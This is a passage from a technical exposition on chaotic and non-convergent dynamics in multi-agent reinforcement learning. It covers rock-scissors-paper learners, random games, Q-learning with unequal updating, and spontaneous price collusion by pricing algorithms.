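With two learners and two actions each, the state is a point in a square, and a constant $E$ confines it to a closed loop, as in matching pennies. Three actions each give a four-dimensional state space. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer note that this is the smallest number of dimensions in which continuous equations with this conservative structure can produce chaos. They studied rock-scissors-paper with an added reward for ties. The table shows the entries of both payoff matrices, with the learner's own action as the row. The tie reward $\epsilon$ is $\epsilon_X$ in $A$ and $\epsilon_Y$ in $B$.

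| | Other plays rock | Other plays scissors | Other plays paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | $\epsilon$ | 1 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | $\epsilon$ | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | −1 | $\epsilon$ |

A win earns 1 and a loss −1, while a tie earns the first learner $\epsilon_X$ and the second $\epsilon_Y$, both between −1 and 1. One example is two broadcasters competing for the same time slot, with an audience that prefers sports to news, news to drama and drama to sports. If both show the same type of programme, the one that makes it better gains viewers at the other's expense, so $\epsilon_X=-\epsilon_Y$ and the game is zero-sum. In the only equilibrium, both learners choose each action a third of the time, regardless of the values of $\epsilon_X$ and $\epsilon_Y$.

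In the zero-sum case with perfect memory, the equations for the log-ratios have the same form as those for frictionless mechanical motion, with $E$ corresponding to energy. Such a system has no attractors, which are states that draw in learners from a range of starting points. Where the learners start can therefore permanently affect the type of motion.

### Poincaré sections and Lyapunov exponents

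A *Poincaré section* shows this motion in two dimensions. Since $E$ is constant, a trajectory stays on a three-dimensional surface within the four-dimensional space. The modeller cuts this surface with a plane and draws a dot each time the trajectory crosses the plane in a chosen direction. A trajectory that repeats exactly leaves a few isolated dots. One that combines two rhythms without ever repeating exactly moves on a doughnut-shaped torus, and its dots trace closed curves. The dots of a chaotic trajectory scatter over an area.

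When ties earned nothing, all the trajectories that Sato and colleagues simulated left closed curves, though there may be exceptions too rare for simulation to find. Some of the tori formed trefoil knots. With tie rewards of $\epsilon_X=-\epsilon_Y=0.5$, some of the curves broke up into scattered dots, while others remained intact among them. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer had earlier seen the same change when they raised the tie reward from 0 to 0.25 and then 0.5, using the same starting points.

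*Lyapunov exponents* measure how sensitive a system is to its starting point. If two trajectories start very close together, their separation grows on average like $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest exponent. A positive $\lambda$ in a bounded system indicates chaos. A four-dimensional system has four exponents, one for each independent direction of separation. Here, they must add up to zero because volumes in the log-ratio coordinates stay constant. The middle two are zero and the outer two are equal and opposite, which provides a check on the calculation.

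The table gives the largest exponent for six starting points with the same $E$ of about 0.744.

| First learner's initial probability of rock | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon_X=-\epsilon_Y=0$ | 0.0009 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| $\epsilon_X=-\epsilon_Y=0.5$ | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.0005 | 0.026 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |

The true exponents in the first row are zero if the motion is regular, so the small positive values show roughly how much error a finite simulation leaves. By that standard, three of the starting points in the second row give chaos and three give regular motion. The regular one at 0.07 lies between two chaotic ones. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found a similar pattern with another set of five starting points. None was chaotic at a tie reward of 0, three were at 0.25 and four were at 0.5. They conclude that nobody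 can predict which type of motion an arbitrary starting point will produce.

An exponent of 0.036 means that a small error doubles about every 19 units of time. Small loops around the equilibrium take about 10.5 units, so the error doubles in slightly less than two loops.

### Cycling between near-pure actions

If the tie rewards do not cancel, the game is no longer zero-sum. The pair's total reward is $\epsilon_X+\epsilon_Y$ when they tie and zero otherwise. With perfect memory and $\beta=1$ for both learners, the calculation for $E$ now gives

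$$\frac{dE}{dt}=(\epsilon_X+\epsilon_Y)\left(x\cdot y-\tfrac13\right),$$

where $x\cdot y=\sum_i x_iy_i$ is the probability of a tie. The right-hand side equals the pair's current total reward minus its total at the equilibrium. The learners therefore move away from the equilibrium whenever they jointly earn more than they would there.

In one simulation by Sato and colleagues, $\epsilon_X=-0.1$ and $\epsilon_Y=0.05$, so each tie gives the pair a combined payoff of $-0.05$. The learners eventually almost never tie. Each plays nearly pure actions, and the pair cycles through six combinations, with the first learner's action listed first: (rock, paper), (scissors, paper), (scissors, rock), (paper, rock), (paper, scissors), (rock, scissors). At each step, the losing learner switches to the action that beats the other's, so the two take turns winning.

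The states in this sequence are rest points of the equations at the corners of the state space, and a loop of paths connecting such points is called a *heteroclinic cycle*. Learners with perfect memory approach the loop but never reach it. With ties almost absent, $E$ rises by about 0.017 per unit of time and the rarely used actions become rarer still. These actions then take longer to recover once they start to bring higher rewards, so the learners stay longer near each corner. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found that these stays lengthen in proportion to the time elapsed. The 2004 paper describes each stay as longer than the previous one by a very small factor, which is equivalent.

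With the signs reversed, $\epsilon_X=0.1$ and $\epsilon_Y=-0.05$, the learners again spend longer and longer near pure actions, but they now visit them in an irregular order. Sato and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the first learner can move to a tie instead of a win, which adds routes out of the corners. They call the result a chaotic transient that never ends. $E$ eventually rises here too. Because the tie rewards have a positive sum, this requires the learners to tie more than a third of the time on average.

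The argument about time averages requires the log-ratios to stay bounded. In the regular cycle they grow in proportion to time, so dividing them by time does not make them shrink to zero, and the averages need not approach the equilibrium.

### What memory loss changes

Memory loss pulls the learners back from the corners and gives the system attractors. When the game is not zero-sum, how fast the learners forget determines whether they can settle at the centre, where each action has probability one third.

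Let $\delta$ and $\kappa$ be small deviations of $x$ and $y$ from the centre. With $\beta=1$ for both learners, the joint equations become

$$\dot\delta=\tfrac13A\kappa-\alpha_X\delta,\qquad \dot\kappa=\tfrac13B\delta-\alpha_Y\kappa .$$

The rows of $A$ and $B$ repeat the same pattern, shifted by one place each time. Both matrices therefore have the eigenvector $(1,z,z^2)$ with $z=e^{2\pi i/3}$, and its eigenvalues are $\epsilon_X+i\sqrt3$ and $\epsilon_Y+i\sqrt3$. This reduces the four-dimensional problem to one equation for the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the learning dynamics and its complex conjugate:

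$$(\lambda+\alpha_X)(\lambda+\alpha_Y)=\tfrac19(\epsilon_X+i\sqrt3)(\epsilon_Y+i\sqrt3).$$

At the boundary between stable and unstable, one eigenvalue is purely imaginary. Substituting $\lambda=i\nu$ and separating the real and imaginary parts gives

$$\nu^2=\alpha_X\alpha_Y+\frac{3-\epsilon_X\epsilon_Y}{9},\qquad \nu(\alpha_X+\alpha_Y)=\frac{\sqrt3\,(\epsilon_X+\epsilon_Y)}{9}.$$

For $\epsilon_X=0.5$, $\epsilon_Y=-0.3$ and $\alpha_Y=0.01$, the first equation puts $\nu$ at about 0.592, and the second then gives $\alpha_X\approx0.0550$. Sato and colleagues report 0.055008938.

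The centre is stable when $\alpha_X$ is above this threshold, because more forgetting makes the real parts of the eigenvalues more negative. The 2004 paper states this correctly when it introduces the example, but later says the centre becomes unstable when $\alpha_X$ is *larger* than the threshold. The paper also places a period-doubling bifurcation at the threshold, but the bifurcation there is a Hopf bifurcation, because a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses the imaginary axis. The rest point gives way to circling with a period of about 10.6 units of time, and period doubling comes later.

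As a rule of thumb, the two memory-loss rates must add up to more than about a third of $|\epsilon_X+\epsilon_Y|$ for the centre to be stable. This fits earlier simulations by Sato and Crutchfield, who held $\epsilon_X$ at 0.5 and both memory-loss rates at 0.01 and varied $\epsilon_Y$. Their learners could reach the equilibrium when the game was nearly zero-sum. For these settings, the eigenvalue equation predicts a stable centre when $\epsilon_Y$ is between about −0.56 and −0.44.

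Below the threshold, the learners in the 2004 example settle into a *limit cycle*, a closed loop that attracts nearby trajectories. Sato and colleagues show stable cycles at $\alpha_X=0.025$ and $0.021$. As $\alpha_X$ falls further, the cycle goes through period doublings, closing only after two circuits, then four, and so on. By $\alpha_X=0.0198$ the motion is chaotic. The largest Lyapunov exponent is positive over a significant part of the range from $\alpha_X=0.01$ to $0.03$.

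At $\alpha_X=0.025$, the learners' entropies oscillate between $\log2$ and $\log3$, so each learner's choice of action is always at least as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. At $\alpha_X=0.01$, they vary chaotically between 0 and $\log3$, so a learner is sometimes almost completely predictable and sometimes fully random. That run took about $10^8$ units of time to reach its long-run behaviour, so a simulation of a million units would have shown only the transient.

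Games further from zero-sum do not always produce more complicated motion. In Sato and Crutchfield's simulations, the tie rewards summed to 0.135 in a chaotic case and to 0.525 in one with a simple limit cycle. However, according to the 2004 paper, chaos with memory loss can occur in this game only if the sum is positive.

### Three learners

Sato and colleagues extend the game to three learners. A learner earns 2 for beating both others, 1 for beating one, −1 for losing to one and −2 for losing to both. If all three actions are the same or all three differ, the round is a tie, and each learner gets its own tie reward. The state space has six dimensions. In both examples, every learner has a memory-loss rate of 0.01.

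With tie rewards of 0.5, −0.365 and 0.8, the three learners follow a complicated limit cycle. With 0.5, −0.3 and 0.6, they move chaotically, with Lyapunov exponents of 0.0452, 0.0065, −0.0003, −0.0192, −0.0385 and −0.0536. The exponents add up to about −0.06, as expected for three learners that each have three actions and forget at a rate of 0.01. Two exponents are positive, so small errors grow in two independent directions. When only two learners played this game, there was never more than one clearly positive exponent.

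The centre is nevertheless stable in both examples. If one learner plays all its actions equally often, the tie rewards add the same amount to each of another learner's actions, so they do not affect its choices. The tie rewards therefore do not affect the eigenvalues at the centre, whose real parts all equal $-\alpha$. A group that starts close enough to the centre settles there, but one that starts elsewhere may cycle or move chaotically forever. Simulations from several distant starting points are therefore worthwhile even when the rest point is stable.

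### How common chaos is

Rock-scissors-paper may not be a typical game, because every action loses to another. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer drew random payoff matrices for two players with 50 actions each. They varied the correlation $\Gamma$ between the players' payoffs from −1 (a zero-sum game) to 0 (unrelated payoffs). The players used a fading memory with full updating, without random sampling. For each combination of $\Gamma$ and $\alpha$, with $\beta=0.01$, Galla and Farmer averaged the results of at least ten games.

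Learning settled when the game was close to zero-sum and memory was short. With longer memory or less opposed payoffs, it usually led to limit cycles or chaos. The attractors often had many dimensions, especially when memory was long and $\Gamma$ was about −0.6, and Galla and Farmer could not explain why. In the most extreme example, an action's probability could fall as low as $10^{-72}$ and later rise until the player used it most of the time. The players' total payoff alternated between quiet periods and bursts of rapid change, a pattern Galla and Farmer compare to financial markets.

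Galla and Farmer's estimates of the attractors' dimension are less certain where the dimension is highest. They ran each simulation for 150,000 steps before measuring and for up to a million steps in all, and discarded runs whose estimated dimension had not stabilised. Only a small fraction of runs in the region of highest dimension passed this test. The boundary between settling and not settling is better supported, since a calculation for infinitely many actions agrees well with the simulations.

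They also ask whether people learn in the chaotic range. Pooled estimates from experiments give $\alpha/\beta$ of about 0.03, low enough to put some non-zero-sum games in or near that range. But those experiments used games with few actions, and the estimates varied considerably between games. The ratio is also in units of reward, so the comparison depends on the size of the payoffs.

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the method to more players. For negatively correlated payoffs, they found that the range in which learning fails to settle grows with the number of players $p$. For uncorrelated payoffs, their theory puts the boundary at

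$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}=\sqrt{(p-1)e},$$

where $e\approx2.718$ and $\beta$ is on a rescaled basis. With three or more players, even zero-sum games can fail to settle when memory loss is weak, which does not happen with two. If payoffs are positively correlated, long memory usually leads to several possible rest points instead of chaos.

The rescaling affects how to read this result. Each action's average reward is a mean over all combinations of the other players' actions. With $p$ players and $N$ actions each, there are $N^{p-1}$ combinations, so the average rewards of different actions become more alike as players join. Sanders and colleagues compensate by multiplying the players' sensitivity by $\sqrt{N^{p-1}}$. The last column of the table reverses this scaling for players with 12 actions each, giving the boundary temperature in standard deviations of the original payoffs.

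| Players | Actions per player in the simulations | Boundary, rescaled | Boundary, original units, 12 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.65 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 12 | 2.33 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.86 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.30 | 0.02 |

The conclusion that chaos becomes the norm with many players therefore applies to players whose sensitivity rises enough to offset the shrinking payoff differences between their actions. If they keep the same temperature in the original units, then under the formula they become more likely to settle as more players join.

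Sanders and colleagues simulated each setting from 500 random starting points for up to 500,000 steps. They counted a run as settled if no probability varied by more than 1 per cent over 10,000 steps, as a cycle if it repeated to within 0.1 per cent, and as chaotic otherwise. The theory's prediction was good for two players with 50 actions, but five players with four actions settled more often than predicted, which Sanders and colleagues attribute to the small number of actions. They say that they also calculated many Lyapunov exponents and that most unsettled runs were chaotic, but they do not publish those figures. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled.

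Hussain and Belardinelli study networks of pairwise games in which each learner's rewards are summed across its neighbours, so adding neighbours does not reduce the weight of each game. Besides random games, they simulated 50 learners playing a network version of the rock-scissors-paper game above. On a ring, the learners settled at a temperature of about 0.3, but the fully connected network needed a much higher one. They call the runs that did not settle non-convergent rather than chaotic, because some may be limit cycles.

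Without simulating anything, a modeller can check a game for *best reply cycles*, which are a warning sign that learning may not converge. A best reply cycle is a loop of action pairs in which the players take turns switching to the best action against the other's current one, as in the six-step sequence for rock-scissors-paper. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* finds that, in two-player games with random payoffs, these cycles predict non-convergence for six well-known learning algorithms. This suggests that non-convergence depends more on the payoffs than on the details of the learning rule. The cycles dominate in competitive games with many actions.

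There may be no limit to how complicated the motion can get. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (2021) shows that replicator dynamics in a suitable matrix game can reproduce the Lorenz attractor, the standard example of the "butterfly effect". The evidence about typical behaviour comes from the random games, because this result shows only that such a matrix exists.

### What chaos means for prediction

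The equations are deterministic, so chaos limits how far ahead an observer can predict but doesn't make prediction impossible. With a largest exponent of 0.036, measuring the learners' starting probabilities a thousand times more precisely extends an accurate forecast by about 190 units of time, or about 18 small loops. Long-run quantities can remain predictable after the forecast has failed. In the zero-sum case with perfect memory, the observer still knows $E$ exactly and what the time averages will approach.

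Sato, Akiyama and Farmer consider whether players can predict each other. If one player's learning follows a regular pattern, an opponent who can extrapolate even crudely can exploit it. They take such an exploitable pattern as a sign that the learning rule is too simple to represent a person. Chaotic learning is much harder to exploit, and if the chaos has more than about five dimensions, the opponent would need an enormous amount of data to make a useful forecast. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach a Nash equilibrium or move chaotically.

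Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable, meaning that any learning algorithm would end in high-dimensional chaos. Their simulations don't establish this, because they use only one family of rules, and the same rules settle in the same games if the players forget fast enough, although they may then settle far from a Nash equilibrium. In the abstract of the 2013 journal version, Galla and Farmer limit their claim about unpredictability to "at least for some learning algorithms". Lechon-Alonso and colleagues cite a weaker result that does hold for all independent learners. No uncoupled learning dynamic, one in which players adjust without using each other's payoffs, converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point.

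### What chaos means for average reward

Chaos does not necessarily lower the learners' average reward. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer note that in the zero-sum game with perfect memory, learners on any trajectory, regular or chaotic, earn the same long-run average as at the Nash equilibrium. Their rewards vary more than at the equilibrium, so a risk-averse learner would prefer the equilibrium.

A more general guarantee follows from the growth equation. With perfect memory, $\log x_i$ changes at the rate $\beta(R_i-\bar R)$. Since $\log x_i$ can never rise above zero, integrating up to time $t$ gives

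$$\frac1t\int_0^t(R_i-\bar R)\,ds\le\frac{\log(1/x_i(0))}{\beta t}.$$

The left-hand side is how much more the learner would have earned on average by always taking action $i$, given what the other learner did. If the learner starts with three equally likely actions and $\beta=1$, this difference is at most about 0.001 after 1,000 units of time. In the long run, the learner therefore earns at least as much on average as it would have with its best fixed action, even if the motion is chaotic. This property is called *no regret*.

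In rock-scissors-paper with memory loss, failing to settle even raises the pair's total reward. With $\beta=1$, the equation for $E$ gains a negative term from forgetting:

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=(\epsilon_X+\epsilon_Y)\left(x\cdot y-\tfrac13\right)-\alpha_X\big[D(x^*\Vert x)+D(x\Vert x^*)\big]-\alpha_Y\big[D(y^*\Vert y)+D(y\Vert y^*)\big].$$

Forgetting keeps $E$ bounded, so its average rate of change over a long run is zero. The first term must be positive on average to balance the others, so the pair earns more in total on any cycle or chaotic attractor than at the centre. With tie rewards of 0.5 and −0.3, the total is 0.067 per round at the centre and can be at most 0.2, which would require every round to be a tie. The calculation does not determine how the two learners share the gain, and the second learner loses 0.3 in every tie.

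Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) prove in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that learning can be chaotic in a large, diverse population whose members have strongly aligned interests. The chaos destabilises the equilibria that are best for the group and makes every member worse off, although the population's average behaviour converges over time. To see how both can happen, suppose two roads each have a delay equal to the share of drivers using them. If the drivers split evenly, everyone's delay is 0.5. If they all switch roads together every day, each road still carries half the traffic on average, but everyone's delay is 1.

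## Checking the equations when only the chosen action is updated

The rest points, cycles and chaos described so far come from equations that assume a learner updates the values of all its actions at every step. Standard Q-learning updates only the value of the action just taken, so the value of a rarely taken action changes slowly, however inaccurate it is. This difference is the most consequential gap between the equations and common algorithms because it remains even when a smaller learning rate removes the randomness from a learner's path.

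### How the likelier action can win

The fading-memory rule of Sato and colleagues shows the problem most clearly. Without the per-use averaging described earlier, the average reward credited to action $i$ is $x_iR_i$ instead of $R_i$, and the value follows

$$\dot Q_i=x_iR_i-\alpha Q_i .$$

With two actions and perfect memory, differentiating the softmax rule now gives

$$\dot x_1=\beta x_1x_2\,(x_1R_1-x_2R_2),$$

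where the replicator equation would have $R_1-R_2$ in the bracket. Suppose both actions earn 1. The replicator equation then predicts no change, but this equation becomes

$$\dot x_1=\beta x_1x_2\,(x_1-x_2).$$

If $x_1=0.6$ and $\beta=0.5$, then $x_1$ rises at a rate of 0.024 and keeps rising until the learner almost always takes the first action. The two actions are equally good, and the first has a higher total only because the learner has taken it more often.

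In this way, a learner can even end up taking the worse action. If the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 2, the bracket is positive whenever $x_1$ is above two thirds, so a learner that starts above that point ends up taking the first action.

Forgetting does not always prevent this. When two actions both earn 1, choosing them equally often is stable only if $\alpha/\beta$ is above one half. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the values used earlier for the coin machines, the learner ends up choosing one of the two actions about 99 per cent of the time. The equations with full updating predict that it chooses both equally often at every positive temperature.

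The level of the rewards now matters. If both actions earn −1 instead of 1, the sign of $\dot x_1$ reverses and the learner returns to choosing both actions equally often. Scoring a loss as 0 instead of −1 can change what the learner does, although the game is strategically the same.

### What survives under Q-learning

Q-learning leaves the value of an untaken action unchanged. In versions that estimate future rewards, the learner also multiplies its highest current value by a *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the reward:

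$$Q_i\leftarrow Q_i+\eta\,\big(r+\gamma\max_kQ_k-Q_i\big)\quad\text{for the chosen action only.}$$

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, keep this future term even though their learners are always in the same situation, and interpret $\gamma$ as the learner's belief about how likely the game is to continue for another round. Averaging over rounds and measuring time in units of $1/\eta$ gives

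$$\dot Q_i=x_i\,\big(R_i+\gamma\max_kQ_k-Q_i\big).$$

The factor $x_i$ now multiplies the whole bracket. Under the softmax rule $x_i$ is never zero, so a value stops changing only when the bracket is zero. This is also the condition under full updating, so the rest points are the same. For example, if two actions both earn 1, a lone Q-learner ends up with equal values for them and chooses them equally often.

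The path to the rest point can be quite different from the path under full updating. Suppose a learner with $T=0.2$ and $\gamma=0$ earns 0.8 from its first action and 1 from its second. Its current values are 0.44 and 0, so it takes the first action 90 per cent of the time. Under full updating, the two values would rise at rates of 0.36 and 1, and the learner would immediately shift towards the better action. When it updates only the chosen action, the rates are 0.32 and 0.1, so it first shifts further towards the worse action. It later reverses and ends up taking the worse action 27 per cent of the time, as it would under full updating.

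The discount factor also starts to affect the dynamics. Under full updating, the future term adds the same amount to every action's value, so it does not change the softmax probabilities. When the learner updates only the chosen action, the action it takes more often receives this addition more often.

Updating only the chosen action makes a single learner with fixed rewards take a less direct path or learn more slowly. With several learners, one learner's delay also affects the others' rewards, which can make a stable rest point unstable.

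### Changing the algorithm to match the equations

In 2003, Tuyls and two co-authors published equations for Q-learning. According to Goll and colleagues, the derivation implicitly assumed that learners update the value of every action at every step. In *Frequency Adjusted Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Kaisers and Tuyls (2010) identified this problem. They found that Q-learners did not always behave as the equations predicted, and that where the two differed, the predicted behaviour was more desirable, so they kept the equations and changed the algorithm.

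Their *frequency-adjusted Q-learning* takes larger steps for actions that the learner takes less often:

$$Q_i\leftarrow Q_i+\eta\,\min\!\Big(\frac{\varphi}{x_i},1\Big)\big(r+\gamma\max_kQ_k-Q_i\big),$$

again for the chosen action only, with $\varphi$ a small positive number. With $\varphi=0.05$, an action with probability 0.9 gets about 6 per cent of a normal step each time the learner takes it, and an action with probability 0.1 gets half a step. As with dividing each reward by its action's probability, both values then move at the same pace on average.

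The cap of 1 keeps the step from becoming too large when a probability is tiny, but it leaves the correction incomplete for any action with a probability below $\varphi$. At a probability of 0.01, for example, the value moves at a fifth of the intended pace. A smaller $\varphi$ makes the equations accurate over a larger range of choice probabilities but slows all learning.

Kaisers and Tuyls tested the algorithm in three classes of two-player, two-action games: those with an action that is always better (the Prisoner's Dilemma), those with several equilibria (the battle of the sexes), and those whose only equilibrium is mixed (matching pennies). The equations described the adjusted algorithm well, and better than they described ordinary Q-learning. This helps a modeller who is free to choose the learning rule, but not someone who has to predict what an existing Q-learning program will do.

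Goll and colleagues complain that some later papers, including Kianercy and Galstyan's, use the equations for Q-learning without mentioning the discrepancy. That seems a little harsh on Kianercy and Galstyan, whose learners average each action's rewards over a batch before updating, which largely avoids the problem.

### Two million rounds of apparent cooperation

Goll and colleagues instead kept the ordinary algorithm and looked for equations that fit it. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both learners use the softmax rule with $\eta=0.01$, $T=1$ and a discount factor of 0.8. The equations with full updating predict that the learners will settle within a few hundred rounds at the rest point of about 23 per cent cooperation, whatever the discount factor.

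In one run, the learners started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The first learner's values were 1.1 for cooperating and −1.1 for defecting, and the second's were 0.4 and −0.4. After a few hundred rounds they seemed to have settled on mutual cooperation, which lasted about two million rounds. They then entered a lopsided phase in which one of them nearly always defected, and finally an oscillation that continued indefinitely.

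A second run started from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48. Its learners entered the lopsided phase almost immediately and began to oscillate after about 70,000 rounds. Both are single runs of a random process, and the timing varies from run to run. Anyone who had stopped the first run after a million rounds could easily have concluded that the pair had learned to cooperate.

The result also depends on the level of the initial values. Only the differences between values affect the choice probabilities, so a learner can start with the same probabilities from values near 0 or near 25. The value 25 is $5/(1-0.8)$, the discounted total from receiving the highest reward forever. Learners that started near 25 first moved towards choosing the actions about equally often and had no long cooperative phase. When initial values are this high, each update lowers the value of the chosen action, so the value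 of the more frequent action falls faster. This brings the values closer together and keeps the learner trying both actions.

With a discount factor of 0.8, the learners eventually oscillated from either starting level, unless they were still in the cooperative phase when the simulation ended. With a discount factor of 0, they again followed different paths from those of the full-updating equations but eventually settled around the predicted rest point. The initial values therefore mainly affected the transient behaviour, while the discount factor determined whether the learners settled.

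### Why rarely updated values matter

To explain these runs, Goll and colleagues use the averaged equation for $Q_i$ above in discrete steps. Their model has four variables, two values for each learner. It cannot be reduced to two cooperation probabilities because the level of the values now affects the dynamics. The model reproduces the overall timescales of the runs but cannot predict exactly when a particular run will change phase.

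During the cooperative phase, the value of cooperating approaches $3/(1-0.8)=15$. If a learner defects against a cooperator, the update moves the value of defecting towards $5+0.8\times15=17$. Both learners would therefore defect more often if their values were accurate. But they start with low values for defecting and rarely update those values while cooperating.

If the value of defecting is 2.5 when the value of cooperating is 15, the learner defects about once in 270,000 rounds. Each defection raises its value by $0.01\times(17-2.5)$, or about 0.145, which shortens the expected wait for the next one by about 13 per cent. By this rough calculation, the learner needs about two million rounds to discover that defecting gives a higher reward.

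The lopsided phase has a similar cause. Suppose the second learner nearly always defects. The first learner's values then approach 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so it cooperates 27 per cent of the time. At that rate, the second learner's accurate values would be about 9.1 and 10.4, and it would cooperate about 22 per cent of the time. But the second learner updates its value for cooperating so rarely that this value stays too low for tens of thousands of rounds.

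When the value catches up, the second learner starts to cooperate more, which raises the first learner's rewards from both actions. The first learner mostly defects, so its value for defecting rises first and it almost stops cooperating. This lowers the second learner's rewards. The second learner updates its value for defecting more often, so that value falls first and it cooperates even more. The learners have now swapped roles, and the process repeats with a shorter period.

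Goll and colleagues find that the rest point loses its stability at a discount factor of about 0.75. Its position does not move, because at rest the future term adds the same amount to both of a learner's values. Their calculation is numerical, but a shorter one gives nearly the same threshold. Let $p$ be the probability of cooperation at the rest point and $s=p(1-p)/T$. Consider a small deviation in which one learner cooperates slightly more than $p$ and the other equally less. In the continuous-time version of the model, two eigenvalues determine whether it grows, and their sum is

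$$-p\,(1+3s)+(1-p)\,(4s-1+\gamma).$$

Their product is always positive here, so the deviation grows if their sum is positive. At $T=1$, $p$ is about 0.227 and $s$ is about 0.175, so the sum is zero at $\gamma\approx0.746$.

The factors $p$ and $1-p$ are the frequencies with which the learner updates its values for cooperating and defecting. Under full updating both would be 1, and the sum would reach zero only at $\gamma=1.82$, which is impossible for a discount factor. Discounting therefore destabilises the rest point only because the learner updates the value of defecting more than three times as often as the value of cooperating.

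Just above the threshold, the learners spiral outwards to a stable cycle. Above about 0.95, they move away from the rest point without circling it. In the model, two learners with identical values still converge to the rest point at a discount factor of 0.8, but any difference between them grows, and actual learners soon differ by chance. The proof that two softmax learners with two actions each always settle does not apply here, because it assumes that the two choice probabilities fully describe the state.

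The threshold also depends on the temperature. By the same formula, it is about 0.45 at $T=0.5$, while at $T=2$ no discount factor below 1 makes the rest point unstable. At the higher temperature, the learners respond less to differences in value and choose the two actions more evenly.

### Prices above the competitive level

Economists studying pricing software have found the same problem. In several simulations, learning programs that set prices for competing firms ended up charging more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, trace one form of this to unequal updating. Because each firm's profit depends on both prices, the programs' estimates can become correlated even if the programs explore independently. They call this "spontaneous coupling".

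In their simplest example, two firms have no costs and charge either 0.5 or 2. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, and total demand is 3 minus the lower price. The firms earn 1 each if both charge 2 and 0.625 each if both charge 0.5. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. A firm therefore earns more at the low price whatever the other firm charges, just as a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma does better by defecting.

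Suppose both firms are charging 2 and one discovers by exploring that 0.5 earns more. It switches, and its rival, which now earns nothing, soon follows. The value of the low price then falls towards 0.625 for both firms. Meanwhile, they rarely try the high price, so its value still mostly reflects what it earned when both were charging it. Once the value of the low price falls below that of the high price, both firms go back to charging 2 at about the same time, which makes the high price profitable again.

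Full updating breaks this cycle. While both firms charge 0.5, each works out that it would have sold nothing at 2, so the value of the high price falls to zero. The only rest point is then the competitive one, and the firms reach it from every starting point. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that if one of a learner's actions is always better than its others, a learner that updates all its values at the same rate will learn that action. The other learners can use different algorithms, but they must keep trying all their actions. Full updating also requires knowing what the actions not chosen would have earned, which an independent learner does not observe.

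The result fits earlier simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), who gave each firm 100 possible prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that firms in those simulations could sustain near-monopoly prices if they updated only their estimate for the price they chose, but priced competitively if they also used the profits they would have made at other prices.

Banchio and Mantegazza's learners use the ε-greedy rule, choosing at random in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds. To see when cooperation can last, Banchio and Mantegazza consider two players who each either keep two dollars or put them into a pool. The pool grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money always pays more. If both players start with the same values, some starting values lead to lasting cooperation as long as

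$$\varepsilon<1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}} .$$

The exploration limit is 18 per cent for $g=1.2$ and 67 per cent for $g=1.8$. Below it, the players alternate between cooperating and defecting. In the continuous-time limit, this cycle shrinks to a point at which both actions have the same value and the players cooperate at least half of the time.

This game has no such point under full updating. Unequal updating therefore changes the set of rest points under the ε-greedy rule, where a learner's behaviour jumps whenever its two values change order, but not under the softmax rule. This is also why Goll and colleagues' finding that cooperation was temporary does not contradict Banchio and Mantegazza.

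Later papers question how often coupling would occur. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes the proof as covering a narrow range of parameters. The 67 per cent limit on exploration is not narrow, but requiring both players to start with identical values is restrictive. When Banchio and Mantegazza drop that requirement, the motion becomes chaotic, although average cooperation stays close to what their formula predicts. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) notes that the coupling can disappear with other learning rates, which agrees with Banchio and Mantegazza's result. It also finds that a different kind of pricing system, again with independent exploration, can produce correlated prices above the competitive level, so unequal updating is not the only possible cause.

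The timing of price changes raises a more serious objection. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, point out that earlier models have firms change their prices either simultaneously or in turns. They simulated two Q-learning firms that chose among 20 prices and updated them at random times, and varied the probability $q$ that both updated together. Profits were well above the competitive level when the firms always updated together and explored little, but close to it when they never updated together. (Asker and his co-authors use "asynchronous" differently, to mean updating only the chosen action.)

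In another experiment, Conjeaud and colleagues let two firms with two prices update together 100,000 times and then separately. While updating together, the firms alternated between high and low prices. Once they updated separately, the firms' estimated values for both prices fell and they mostly charged the low price. Conjeaud and colleagues explain that when one firm returns to the high price, its rival keeps the low price until its own next update, so the first firm earns little and goes back to the low price. They show only one representative run, but it fits the averages over 100 runs in the main simulations.

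Their results also show why high profits alone do not establish coupling. As exploration increased, profits fell, then rose again because firms that choose at random charge high prices more often. Firms that could see each other's current price kept prices high even without simultaneous updates, but they are not independent learners, since they respond to their rival's price as well as to their own rewards.

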